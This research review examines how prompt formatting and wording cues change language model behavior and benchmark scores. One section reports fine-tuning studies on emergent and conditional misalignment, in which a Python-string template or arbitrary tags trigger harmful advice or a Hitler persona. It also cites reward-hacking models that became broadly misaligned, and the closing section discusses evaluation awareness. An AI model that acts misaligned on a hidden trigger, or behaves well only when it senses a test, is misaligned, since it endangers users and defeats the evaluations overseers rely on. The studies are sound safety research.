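Tülu 3's training data also include tasks that require extracting facts from a passage. The prompts for these tasks have a recognizable style, with phrases like "You will be shown" and labels like "Context:", and they ask for replies such as "YES" or "No".

Murray and colleagues took 1,500 logical reasoning questions from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, and rewrote them in this style without asking for any particular form of answer. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, and many were a single word. Its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which was trained on different data, wrote answers of about the same length as before, and its accuracy barely changed.

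The rewriting probably did not make the questions much harder, or Qwen2 would have done worse too. Tülu 3 more likely lost accuracy because it skipped the reasoning steps before the answer. But Qwen2 also differs from Tülu 3 in its pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of post-training. Another model built on Llama 3.1 would have been a better control.

The new style is not completely neutral either. A form-like layout might also lead a person to give a short answer, just as multiple-choice options suggest that a question belongs to a test.

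### Removing a pattern from the training data

A match between training data and behavior could still be a coincidence. To test for causation, researchers have to change the data and retrain the model, which Murray and colleagues did for a harmless behavior in Tülu 3. The model often ends its solutions to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct". The cue is a layout that labels the parts "1." and "2." or "Role A" and "Role B". More than 100,000 training examples show this pattern, and 93% of the answers to problems with numbered parts include the phrase.

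They trained a series of models on different numbers of these examples, some with the phrase and some with it deleted. Models that never saw the phrase in post-training never used it, so the habit did not come from pretraining. The models used the phrase less often when the training data contained more answers without it.

This is good evidence that post-training can tie a response to a layout, although two-part problems may also differ from other problems in content. Murray and colleagues did not retrain models without the LaTeX or data-extraction patterns. The evidence that those patterns caused the behavior comes from the patterns in the data and from the change in behavior when the researchers added the same features to new questions.

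### Cues in the wording

Some of the failures in the same study come from wording rather than formatting. A developer can change how software lays out a prompt but cannot control how users phrase their questions.

The second retraining experiment concerned wording. One collection in Tülu 3's data teaches the model to challenge false assumptions. About 250 of its 11,000 prompts ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims in the same form, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The researchers retrained the model after removing some of these prompts or adding questions about real inventions with normal answers. Either change made the false rejections rarer, and the retrained models still rejected over 90% of the false claims.

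Vocabulary can be a cue too. Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded questions with code that nobody asked for. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses come from one coding collection.

Wording and formatting are hard to separate in Claude Haiku 4.5's rejection of correct sums, described in the first section. Murray and colleagues asked it about 2+5=7 in many variations, 20 times each:

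| Prompt | Share of replies that rejected the sum |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is 2 + 5 = 7? | 100% |
| Is 2.0+5=7? | 100% |
| Is 2+5.0=7? | 5% |
| Is (2+5)=7? | 0% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |

Spaces made no difference, but a pair of brackets removed the error completely. So did replacing "correct" with "true" in the longer question. Murray and colleagues found no clear rule behind the results.

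### Searching for cues

Developers usually do not know which cues their models have learned. Murray and colleagues built one program to find unwanted behavior and another to trace it to the training data.

The search program, SURF, needs only a model's replies. The user describes an unwanted behavior, such as giving code that nobody asked for. SURF then combines up to five features from a long list, such as "the query is in Russian", and has a language model write prompts with those features. Another model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the behavior. SURF keeps the prompts with the highest scores and gives each feature *a* a weight for the next round:

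w(a) = sum of the scores of the kept prompts that have feature *a*

Features that often occur in successful prompts therefore come up more often. The scores usually level off after 5 to 15 rounds.

When SURF searched for prompts that make models write unneeded code, 32% of the 75 final prompts for Claude Opus 4.5 did so, compared with 28% for Haiku 4.5, 12% for Gemini 3 and none for GPT-5.1. Because the search targeted such prompts, these percentages do not measure how often users see the problem. They also cover prompts with every kind of cue, not only formatting.

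The tracing program, TURF, needs the training data. It takes the feature of a bad reply that best explains the failure, such as "provides extensive code examples", and finds the 1,000 most similar features of training answers. It then counts how often each feature appears in the prompts for those answers. For the unwanted code, 831 of the 1,000 matches had prompts with formal and elaborate vocabulary. TURF doesn't adjust this count for how common a feature is in the data overall, so a high count justifies an experiment but doesn't prove a cause.

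Many of these tests used a single prompt with nothing before it, so they may overstate how often the problem occurs in longer conversations. Tülu 3 rejected true inventions less often when other exchanges came first, even when those exchanges were examples of rejections. Claude models also failed much less often when Anthropic's published system prompts were added. Ronacher saw the opposite with invented tool fields, which appeared only after a long history.

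Larger models learn such cues too. Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the first stage of post-training. All three sizes had clearly learned the link between cue and behavior in each of three tests, one of which checked whether a question in Malay leads to a shorter answer.

### Misaligned answers inside a Python string

The habits described so far waste time or lower accuracy, but a cue can also trigger harmful behavior if the training data contained examples of it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this spread from a narrow task to general behavior "emergent misalignment."

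One proposed remedy is to mix the harmful examples with ordinary ones. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and benign chats. They deliberately trained these models on harmful data, so the results do not describe the models OpenAI released.

They asked eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. In a second test, a system prompt told the model to put its answer into a Python string by filling in this template:

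```
my_answer = """
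## COMPLETE CODE HERE
"""
```

These are the shares of misaligned answers, averaged over at least three training runs per mixture:

| Model | No template, any mixture up to 90% insecure code | Template, 20% insecure code | Template, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The models looked almost completely safe without the template, but with it they again gave harmful advice and endorsed extreme views on subjects unrelated to code. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. The online summary of *Conditional misalignment* gives the example of a model that writes a harmless poem on request but becomes misaligned when asked to put the poem in a Python string.

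When the share of insecure code in GPT-4o's training data was cut from 90% to 20%, the model's rate of misaligned answers in the template fell by less than three percentage points. On some questions, a smaller share of insecure code led to more misaligned answers, and repeated training runs suggest that this was not due to chance.

### Benign training afterwards

Benign training after the harmful training worked much better. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 benign chats. With the Python template, the resulting model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time (roughly ten in 2,400), about ten times as often as without the template. Most of these answers came from two of the eight questions. GPT-4o without any of this fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers.

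So the cue still had an effect, but a very weak one. The experiment does not show that training in sequence is generally better than mixing, because the amounts of data differed. A rate of 0.41% could still matter in a model that answers millions of coding requests, and a test with a few hundred questions could easily miss it.

Related evidence comes from more realistic training. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning became more broadly misaligned. Later safety training on chats removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent. But chats and agent tasks differ in much more than format.

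### Does the template change only the format?

The Python template puts the model in a coding context, which is where it learned to behave badly. The template also repeats part of the training data. An insecure-code example in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) contains the words "COMPLETE CODE HERE", as the template does.

Another result from the same experiment supports this reading. A plain note that the user was a professional Python programmer also produced more misaligned answers, even though it left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The increase was smaller than with code templates. The format may have an effect beyond that of the topic, or the templates may be stronger signs of code.

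A topic can trigger learned behavior without any special format. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user wrote that they felt bored, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user wrote that they felt bored on a fishing trip. *ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) found a much larger effect in Qwen2.5-7B trained on a mix of bad medical advice and safe answers. Adding one sentence about the user's medical situation to questions raised the share of misaligned answers from 5.6% to 58.2%, though some of those questions could pass for requests for medical advice.

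A format unrelated to code can also be a cue. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the training prompts asked for harmful advice between a start tag and an end tag. Models trained only on harmful medical advice in this format gave misaligned answers 12.2% to 22.8% of the time when a new prompt asked for the tags, and 0.0% to 1.0% of the time when it did not. Because the tags are arbitrary, this is better evidence for a pure format cue than the Python template is.

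An earlier experiment, which Dubiński and colleagues repeated and extended, supports the same conclusion. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, together with 3,000 ordinary examples. Only the 90 questions came with an instruction to put the answer between special tags. When a later prompt included the same instruction, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Without the instruction, it behaved normally.

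Arbitrary features do not always become strong cues. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct models trained on risky financial advice, each with a fixed system message such as a random code or a future date. Their misalignment depended only weakly on that message, and the dependence was weakest when the message was a string of digits. This may be because the tags in the other experiments shaped the answer itself, while a session number in a system message has no bearing on what the model writes.

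The 22.3% therefore measures the combined effect of a format and a topic, not the effect of format alone. The distinction may not matter much to the developer of a coding agent, which would usually encounter both together.

### The same harmful content in another format

The format of harmful training data also affects how much misalignment shows up later. Li and colleagues changed the format of three datasets but kept their content. They turned chats with bad medical advice and chats with odd tastes in art and music into code, and they turned the insecure code into advice. In one chat, a user asks what music the assistant likes, and the assistant names out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite kind of music, and the function returns the same answer.

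The share of misaligned answers fell in every model and dataset tested, by 52.5% on average, so for the two sets of chats, the same content did less damage as code.

The result for insecure code is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues write that advice causes more misalignment than code, which would mean that rewriting the insecure code as advice increased misalignment. But they also describe drops in misalignment after changing advice to code "and vice versa". If misalignment fell in both directions, rewriting the data may have weakened the effect regardless of format.

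Li and colleagues propose that misalignment spreads most to prompts that resemble the training data. To test this, they ran models before fine-tuning and recorded the internal activations for the training prompts and for 822 other chat prompts. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to the prompts whose activations had been closer to the training prompts' average. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, some with newer models such as Qwen3.5-27B. This figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because they averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the layer that gave the best result.

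Under this explanation, the 52.5% drop may also be less reassuring, because the test used ordinary chat questions, which look more like advice than code. A model trained on harmful code could do well on them and still be misaligned when a prompt looks like code, as GPT-4o was with the Python template.

Small changes to a prompt also affect these models' behavior. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of each of the eight standard questions, in 200 ways. The average harmfulness score varied by 51 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. The typical change is probably smaller, because this range compares the most extreme of the 200 versions. These models had also learned harmful behavior from deliberate training, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary models.

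### Training examples that break the link

If a cue works because it always appears with one behavior, examples that pair it with a different behavior should weaken its effect. The questions about real inventions did this for Tülu 3. Mai and Kaczér tried the same approach against conditional misalignment.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of bad advice and added safe examples equal to 20% of that number. In their method, ContextLift, half of the safe examples are copies of the other half with an extra sentence from the harmful data's prompts. A question about a Disney character's Instagram account, for instance, might follow the sentence "I'm feeling really overwhelmed with all these security alerts on my laptop." The answer to the question stays the same. These are the shares of misaligned answers on the standard questions:

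| Safe examples and test | Security advice | Legal advice | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no cue | 1.9% | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| Ordinary, with cue | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| ContextLift, with cue | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Copies without the extra sentence did not help, so the improvement came from the sentences, not from repeating safe examples. Sentences from everyday chats provided about three quarters of the benefit. A developer could therefore get much of the protection without knowing which topic the harmful data covered.

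The method does not remove the narrow habit. When asked for advice in the area the harmful data covered, the models still gave bad advice more than 90% of the time.

For a format cue, the equivalent would be benign answers inside Python strings. Mai and Kaczér could not test this properly because the mixtures with insecure code hardly affected Qwen2.5-7B. Even with no safe examples added, the model gave at most 2.4% misaligned answers with the coding prompt, compared with 22.3% for GPT-4o.

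## Benchmark scores that change with one separator

Many benchmark prompts begin with a few solved questions, called few-shot examples, which show the model what kind of answer to give. Evaluators usually separate these examples with line breaks, but a comma or a hash sign would also work.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tested 30 separators: the line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols. They left the examples and the questions unchanged. With a hash sign, part of a prompt would look roughly like this:

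```
What is 2 + 3?
A. 4
B. 5
Answer:B#What is 7 - 4?
A. 3
B. 2
Answer:
```

On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, these were the lowest and highest scores of five instruction-tuned models:

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% with & | 52.0% with a line break | 18.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5% with # | 65.0% with ! | 23.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8% with ? | 60.2% with ! | 29.4 |
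| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2% with ) | 80.2% with ! | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% with ? | 78.6% with @ | 45.6 |

The full results contain an even lower score for Qwen, 40.1% with a dollar sign, which would make its spread 25 points.

The spreads of the four open models were only 2 to 10 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC grid puzzles, but 5 to 40 points on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. A single character can account for most of a spread. Gemma scored 65% on CommonsenseQA with a question mark as the separator and between 79% and 81% with each of the other 29 separators.

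Based on the two Llama models, Su and colleagues conclude that larger models are just as brittle. The spread was slightly smaller for the 70-billion-parameter model than for the 8-billion-parameter model on MMLU, and it fell from 5.8 to 2.6 points on ARC-Challenge, but it rose from 29 to 40 points on CommonsenseQA.

They also write that changing a single character can put any model in the lead. Their own scores do not support this if every model gets the same separator. Among the three small models, Qwen leads on MMLU with 25 of the separators, Gemma leads with the other five, and Llama never leads. Llama can lead only if the models get different separators, for example a line break for Llama and a question mark for the other two. Still, switching the separator from % to # moves Gemma from 9 points behind Qwen to 8 points ahead.

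### How the software scored the answers

For the open models, the scoring software compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers and took the most probable one. Every question therefore got a valid answer. The software did not parse written replies, so extra words or odd punctuation in a reply could not invalidate an answer.

The method has a different weakness. An instruction-tuned model may prefer to begin with a phrase such as "The correct answer is". The software then compares several unlikely continuations, and a small change in the prompt can determine which one scores highest.

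Some of the scores suggest that this happened. Llama-3.1-70B averaged 52% on CommonsenseQA across the separators, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B averaged 82%. Llama-3.1-8B never scored above 52% on MMLU, but a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned, and that had probably learned no more, scored 57% to 58% with every separator.

The fine-tuned model is also a counterexample to the claim that brittleness is pervasive, because its MMLU scores varied by only 1.2 points. Su and colleagues trained it as a baseline to test whether fine-tuning with randomly varied separators would reduce the spread. It did not, but the baseline had almost no spread to reduce. They do not give the model's scores from before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether ordinary fine-tuning had made it robust.

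GPT-4o's 45.6-point spread is the least reliable of the five. OpenAI's API did not provide the necessary probabilities, so the researchers had GPT-4o write its answers and extracted the letter with a search pattern. The pattern accepts a letter, with or without a closing bracket, only if a full stop, a space or the end of the text follows, so it would reject "B?" and "B: 5".

GPT-4o scored lowest with the question mark (33%) and the colon (49%), and its next lowest score was 61%. It may have copied the separator after its answer, as the examples seemed to show, and the pattern would reject such a reply. But this cannot fully explain the low scores, because the pattern would also reject "B@", and the @ sign gave the best score. The paper does not report how many replies the pattern rejected.

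### Naming the separator in the prompt

As a remedy, Su and colleagues added a line at the top that said which character separated the examples. They report that this made the models more robust. It did raise average scores, but its effect on the spread was much less consistent:

| Benchmark and model | Average score | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.8% → 42.7% | 18.3 → 17.5 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7% → 63.9% | 25.0 → 15.7 |
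| MMLU, Llama-3.1-70B | 73.7% → 76.5% | 16.1 → 16.5 |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9% → 57.8% | 29.1 → 46.4 |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 81.7% → 83.1% | 5.1 → 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama-3.1-70B | 52.2% → 77.8% | 40.0 → 17.9 |

The large gains on CommonsenseQA may have little to do with the separator. According to the replication instructions, the MMLU prompts already had an introductory line, and the researchers only added the separator to it. For CommonsenseQA, they added the whole line, which also introduced the text as multiple-choice questions with answers. Testing the line without the separator would have shown which part helped.

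They also recommend two separators that did well in most of their tests, the line break and the exclamation mark.

### Does the separator steer attention?

The researchers used a dictionary task to find out what goes wrong inside a model. The prompt lists keys with their values, and the model must return the value for one key. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator.

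They then compared the line break with a plain space. The right key's score, relative to the other keys, was 25% higher with the line break, a statistically significant difference. Su and colleagues call these attention scores and conclude that a good separator steers attention to the relevant part of the prompt. But they calculated the scores by feature ablation, which removes a piece of the input and measures how much the output changes. The scores therefore measure each key's influence on the answer, which is not the same as attention.

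The right key should also have more influence whenever a model answers correctly, whatever the reason. The result fits the idea that separators help a model find the relevant item. But it comes from one small model and one pair of separators, and it does not show that attention causes the gap in accuracy.

### FormatSpread, the 2023 method

Researchers have worried that trivial formatting can decide a benchmark score since at least 2023, when Sclar and colleagues reported the 76-point gap described in the first section. They found it with FormatSpread, a program that searches for the best and worst formats for the same prompt.

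FormatSpread describes a prompt as a series of fields, such as "Passage: (text)" and "Answer: (text)". It can change the capital letters in a label, the separator after it, the space between fields and the numbering of options, but it never changes the words. Testing every combination on every question would be expensive, so the program treats the formats like slot machines with unknown odds and uses a method called Thompson sampling:

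1. For each format, it keeps a count of right and wrong answers so far.
2. It draws a plausible accuracy for each format from the distribution Beta(α + right, β + wrong), where α and β express the initial expectation.
3. It tests the format with the highest draw on a new batch of questions and updates the counts.

After using half the budget, the program switches to picking the lowest draw to find the worst format. Formats with few tests have widely varying draws, so the program keeps testing them until it has enough evidence to drop them. In a test with 320 formats and 51,200 answers, it came within 1 point of the true spread. Dividing the same number of answers equally among the formats gave an error of 4 points.

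With GPT-3.5, the search cost less than $10 per task on average. The median spread over 53 tasks was 6.4 points, and the largest was 56.

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that the effect of a single change, such as a different separator, depended on how answers were scored. When the start of the model's reply had to match the right answer, 24% of the changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points. That share fell to 11% when the software compared the probabilities of the valid answers instead.

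Unreadable replies cannot explain some of the most extreme changes, because the scores were based on probabilities. In one task, LLaMA-2-7B had to sort short passages into four types of stereotype, and deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised its accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Guessing would score about 25% if the four types were equally common, so with the colons the model must have given a wrong label the highest probability almost every time. This could be a bias toward one label, so it does not show that the model misunderstood the passages.

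Changing the format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in another format 14% of the time.

### Letting a model judge the answers

Hua and colleagues argue that most reported sensitivity is an artifact of scoring. For Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, the example from the first section, using Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge cut the standard deviation of accuracy across 12 templates from 0.28 to 0.005. In the text, they also report that accuracy under the judge varied by 0.17, but this must be an error, because 12 scores with a range of 0.17 have a standard deviation of at least 0.035. The paper's tables support the 0.005 figure, and a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave almost the same result.

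The templates explain much of the difference. Five of the 12 ask for a reply that begins with set words, such as "I have chosen option" or "The answer is". A model that follows this instruction will assign a low probability to starting with a letter or number, so comparing the options' probabilities at that point is a poor guide to which one it would choose. Few evaluators would combine such a template with this scoring method, so the 0.28 probably overstates how much scores vary in practice.

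The judge also made rankings more stable. Hua and colleagues measured this by the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 if every template puts the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated:

| Benchmark | Probabilities, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
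| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

On GPQA Diamond, the ranking of the four open models still changed considerably. The correlation is higher across all seven models, possibly because the three added models, two from OpenAI and one from Google, are stronger and so easy to rank above the rest.

Rules can sometimes score answers as well as a judge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, rules that recognize equivalent formulas gave a rank correlation of 0.96, the same as the judge. Cruder rules did worse. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the rules count shared words, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the reference answer is "50 years".

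Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B appear in both 2025 studies, so their ARC-Challenge scores can be roughly compared. Across the 30 separators, Llama scored 42% to 48% and Gemma 59% to 70%. Under the judge, Llama averaged 83% and Gemma 90%. The prompts differed too, but gaps this large suggest that the separator study greatly underestimated what these models could do. Rerunning that study with written answers and a judge would be the most direct way to measure how much of its spread comes from scoring, but nobody appears to have done so.

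Prompt format also affects language models used as judges. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini on choosing the better of two responses, using two judging prompts with the same meaning. GPT-4o-mini's usual choice was the same under both prompts for eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's for seven. Human annotators mostly agreed with the judge when it checked answers against a known solution, but that task is much easier than choosing between two responses.

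### When a correct answer breaks the rules

An unreadable answer is sometimes a real failure. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, collected 140,000 answers from four open models on seven benchmarks. The questions stayed the same, but five sets of instructions asked for different reply formats, including a bare answer, JSON and labelled lines. These are the average gaps between the best and worst format, for accuracy and for the share of replies that the software could read:

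| Model | Accuracy | Readable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 points | 96.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Phi-4 did worst with JSON. The instructions ruled out Markdown, but Phi-4 began 85% of its replies with a Markdown code fence, the marks that set off a block of code. The software could read only 2.8% of its JSON replies, and Phi-4's accuracy was 0.7%.

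Whether this is a flaw in the model depends on the purpose of the test. If the test is meant to measure Phi-4's knowledge of science or arithmetic, the 0.7% is an artifact, and removing the code fence would be a fair correction. But if another program has to read the reply, as with an agent's tool calls, a model that doesn't follow the required format has failed at its task.

The test also allowed only 24 tokens per reply. One format asked for reasoning before the answer, so some replies probably reached the limit before giving an answer. A higher limit might have narrowed the gaps.

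### Answers that change while the average holds

To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had three students grade the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all wrong. That share ranged from 88% for SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, to 52% for GPQA Diamond.

They take this as evidence that templates have little effect. But it also means that about one question in four changed between right and wrong, and on GPQA Diamond nearly half did. Some of these changes may be grading mistakes, since one mistake in 12 is enough to break the agreement. The changes can't come from random sampling, because the models always chose the most probable next token. As in the code experiments, gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

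The 12 templates also varied only the wording of the instructions, the option labels and the requested answer format. The questions were ordinary text, so the results don't measure how models handle different layouts of tables or other data. In a table, a wrong answer taken from the right row but the wrong column is evidence that the model really misread the input.

### Fifty models from the inside

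*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the scoring problem by measuring sensitivity in the computation that produces an answer. It tests 50 open models with five templates that differ only in details such as capital letters and separators.

Their method masks words in a question and records how the model's log-odds of the right answer change. From this they calculate how much words contribute together, beyond what each contributes alone. For "lay" and "eggs", in a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the simplest version is

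I(lay, eggs) = v(both) − v(lay) − v(eggs) + v(neither)

Here v is the log-odds when only the words in brackets are visible. If this joint effect is a with one template and b with another, the change is

|a − b| / ((|a| + |b|) / 2)

The result is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if the effect disappears or reverses. The sensitivity score is the average of these results over all strong effects, questions and pairs of templates.

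The scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even the best score is high, about what an effect would produce if it shrank to less than a quarter of its size. Most of the strong effects were unstable even when the model's final answer stayed the same.

Sensitivity was lower in models that were instruction-tuned or had more parameters, and when prompts included few-shot examples. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were also less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, even when the number of active parameters was similar.

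The finding on size and the separator study can both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. The separator study compared two models by their accuracy, while the finding on size comes from comparing many models by an internal measure. A model's internal effects can become more stable while its score on one benchmark becomes less stable. The internal measure tends to be lower for models that give the same answer across templates, but it does not predict how many points a score will move.

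The findings on few-shot examples are easier to reconcile. Examples show the model what kind of answer to give, which should make details in the rest of the prompt less important, but they also add separators that a prompt without examples does not have.

### Questions without a right answer

Researchers also give models political and social surveys and read the answers as the models' values. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compares survey questions with factual ones, using models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, but does not give the exact versions.

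They changed one aspect of the prompt at a time and measured consistency as the share of versions that produced the most common answer. If a model agrees with a statement in eight out of ten layouts, its consistency is 0.8. These are some of the averages:

| Change | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
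| Layout, such as spacing and separators | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| All changes | 0.849 | 0.787 |

Synonyms affected factual and opinion questions about equally, but a new layout changed opinions much more often than factual answers. This is possibly because knowing the right answer keeps a model's factual replies stable, and it has nothing comparable for opinions. A political test given in a single layout may therefore partly measure the effect of that layout.

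The figures for option order are harder to interpret. When the researchers replaced the labels, they converted each reply back to the original option before comparing replies, but the description of the method does not make clear whether they did the same after reordering the options of opinion questions. If they compared letters instead, a model that always chose "agree" would look inconsistent when "agree" moved from A to D.

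### Results for newer models

Recent leading models seem much less sensitive to stray characters. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks. One group of changes padded the start and end of the prompt with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks. Another changed the words, for example with typos, deleted function words or extra spaces. These are the average drops in accuracy under the most harmful change in each group:

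| Model | Padding | Changed words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.8 points | 9.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6 | 9.4 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that frontier models are about as sensitive as open ones, which is true for changed words but not for padding, the change most similar to a new separator. Each test ran only once, so some of the variation may be random.

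They also report that a single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. A swap between two nearly tied models counts as a new ranking. Quotation marks and line breaks changed the order most, with a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.67 with the original when the prompt contained no examples.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared several prompts, including one with a fixed format, on 1,037 law school admission questions. Changing the prompt moved the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 by no more than 2 points in any comparison. But frontier models scored 97% to 99%, which leaves little room for a difference.

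*LinAlg-Bench* (2026) shows that the effect of format depends on task difficulty, using matrix problems written in LaTeX, as lists or as tables. With 4×4 matrices, the format made almost no difference for any model. With 5×5 matrices, Gemini solved all 30 problems of one type in every format, and GPT-4o solved none in any format. The format affected only the models in between, and in different ways. A model may therefore look robust only because a benchmark is too easy or too hard for it.

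Other tests show that prompt layout still affects capable models when the task is difficult. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) had models calculate flows in electrical networks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was three times as large with its worst prompt format as with its best. Claude Sonnet 4.5's error varied much less, and its worst format was the one that worked best for Gemini. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), plain text was the best tested format for Claude Sonnet 5 with prompts of 512,000 tokens and the worst for Claude Haiku with prompts of 128,000.

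Some large gaps would remain even with a better scoring method. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, asked GPT-5.4 whether contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. With the benchmark's standard few-shot prompt, the model answered yes for almost every clause and got 53.9% of the 154 clauses right. With the instructions and the clause but no examples, it got 92.9% right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96% and 97% with the standard prompt.

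The authors work for a company that sells a competing system, but they published this result, which makes GPT-5.4 look better than their main comparison does. Removing the examples changes more than the format, so the result doesn't isolate format sensitivity. A plain "yes" is easy to read, and any judge would have marked the same answers wrong. GPT-5.4 could do the task, but the prompt led it to give the wrong answers.

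## Designing evaluations that separate format from ability

Researchers can also mistake an effect of format for the property they want to measure. This happened in research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, its safety results are a poor predictor of how it will treat real users.

### A probe that detected layout

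Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's activations to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. The probe they used most reached an AUROC of 0.816, meaning it would rank a random test prompt above a random ordinary one about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also classified most prompts from three of four deception tests as tests. They concluded that the model represents the difference internally, but noticed that the prompts classified as tests often had more structure or formatting.

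Benchmark questions usually have lettered options and fixed labels, while users type free text, so a probe could separate the two by layout alone. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, checked this by varying layout and context independently:

| Layout | Test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | questions from MMLU, GSM8K and a school science test | user requests rewritten as benchmark items |
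| Free text | opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue test | original user requests |

Devbunova trained one probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and original user requests, and another on all four groups. Both read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are the shares of prompts that each probe classified as tests:

| Prompts | Usual probe | Crossed probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
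| Dialogue openings from MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark items | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to detect layout. Length cannot explain its errors, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and user requests in its training data. Formal style cannot explain them either, because the probe still classified requests as ordinary when they were rewritten in an academic tone without the benchmark layout.

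The crossed probe's success is harder to interpret. The opening line of a MuTual dialogue may contain no sign that it comes from a test, so the probe may have learned only to tell MuTual's dialogues from users' requests. Devbunova also scored it only on held-out prompts from the same four groups, not on prompts from a new source. The study covers one small model, and Devbunova does not claim that models cannot recognize tests. But the study does show that a probe can be almost perfectly accurate on the usual data while detecting only layout.

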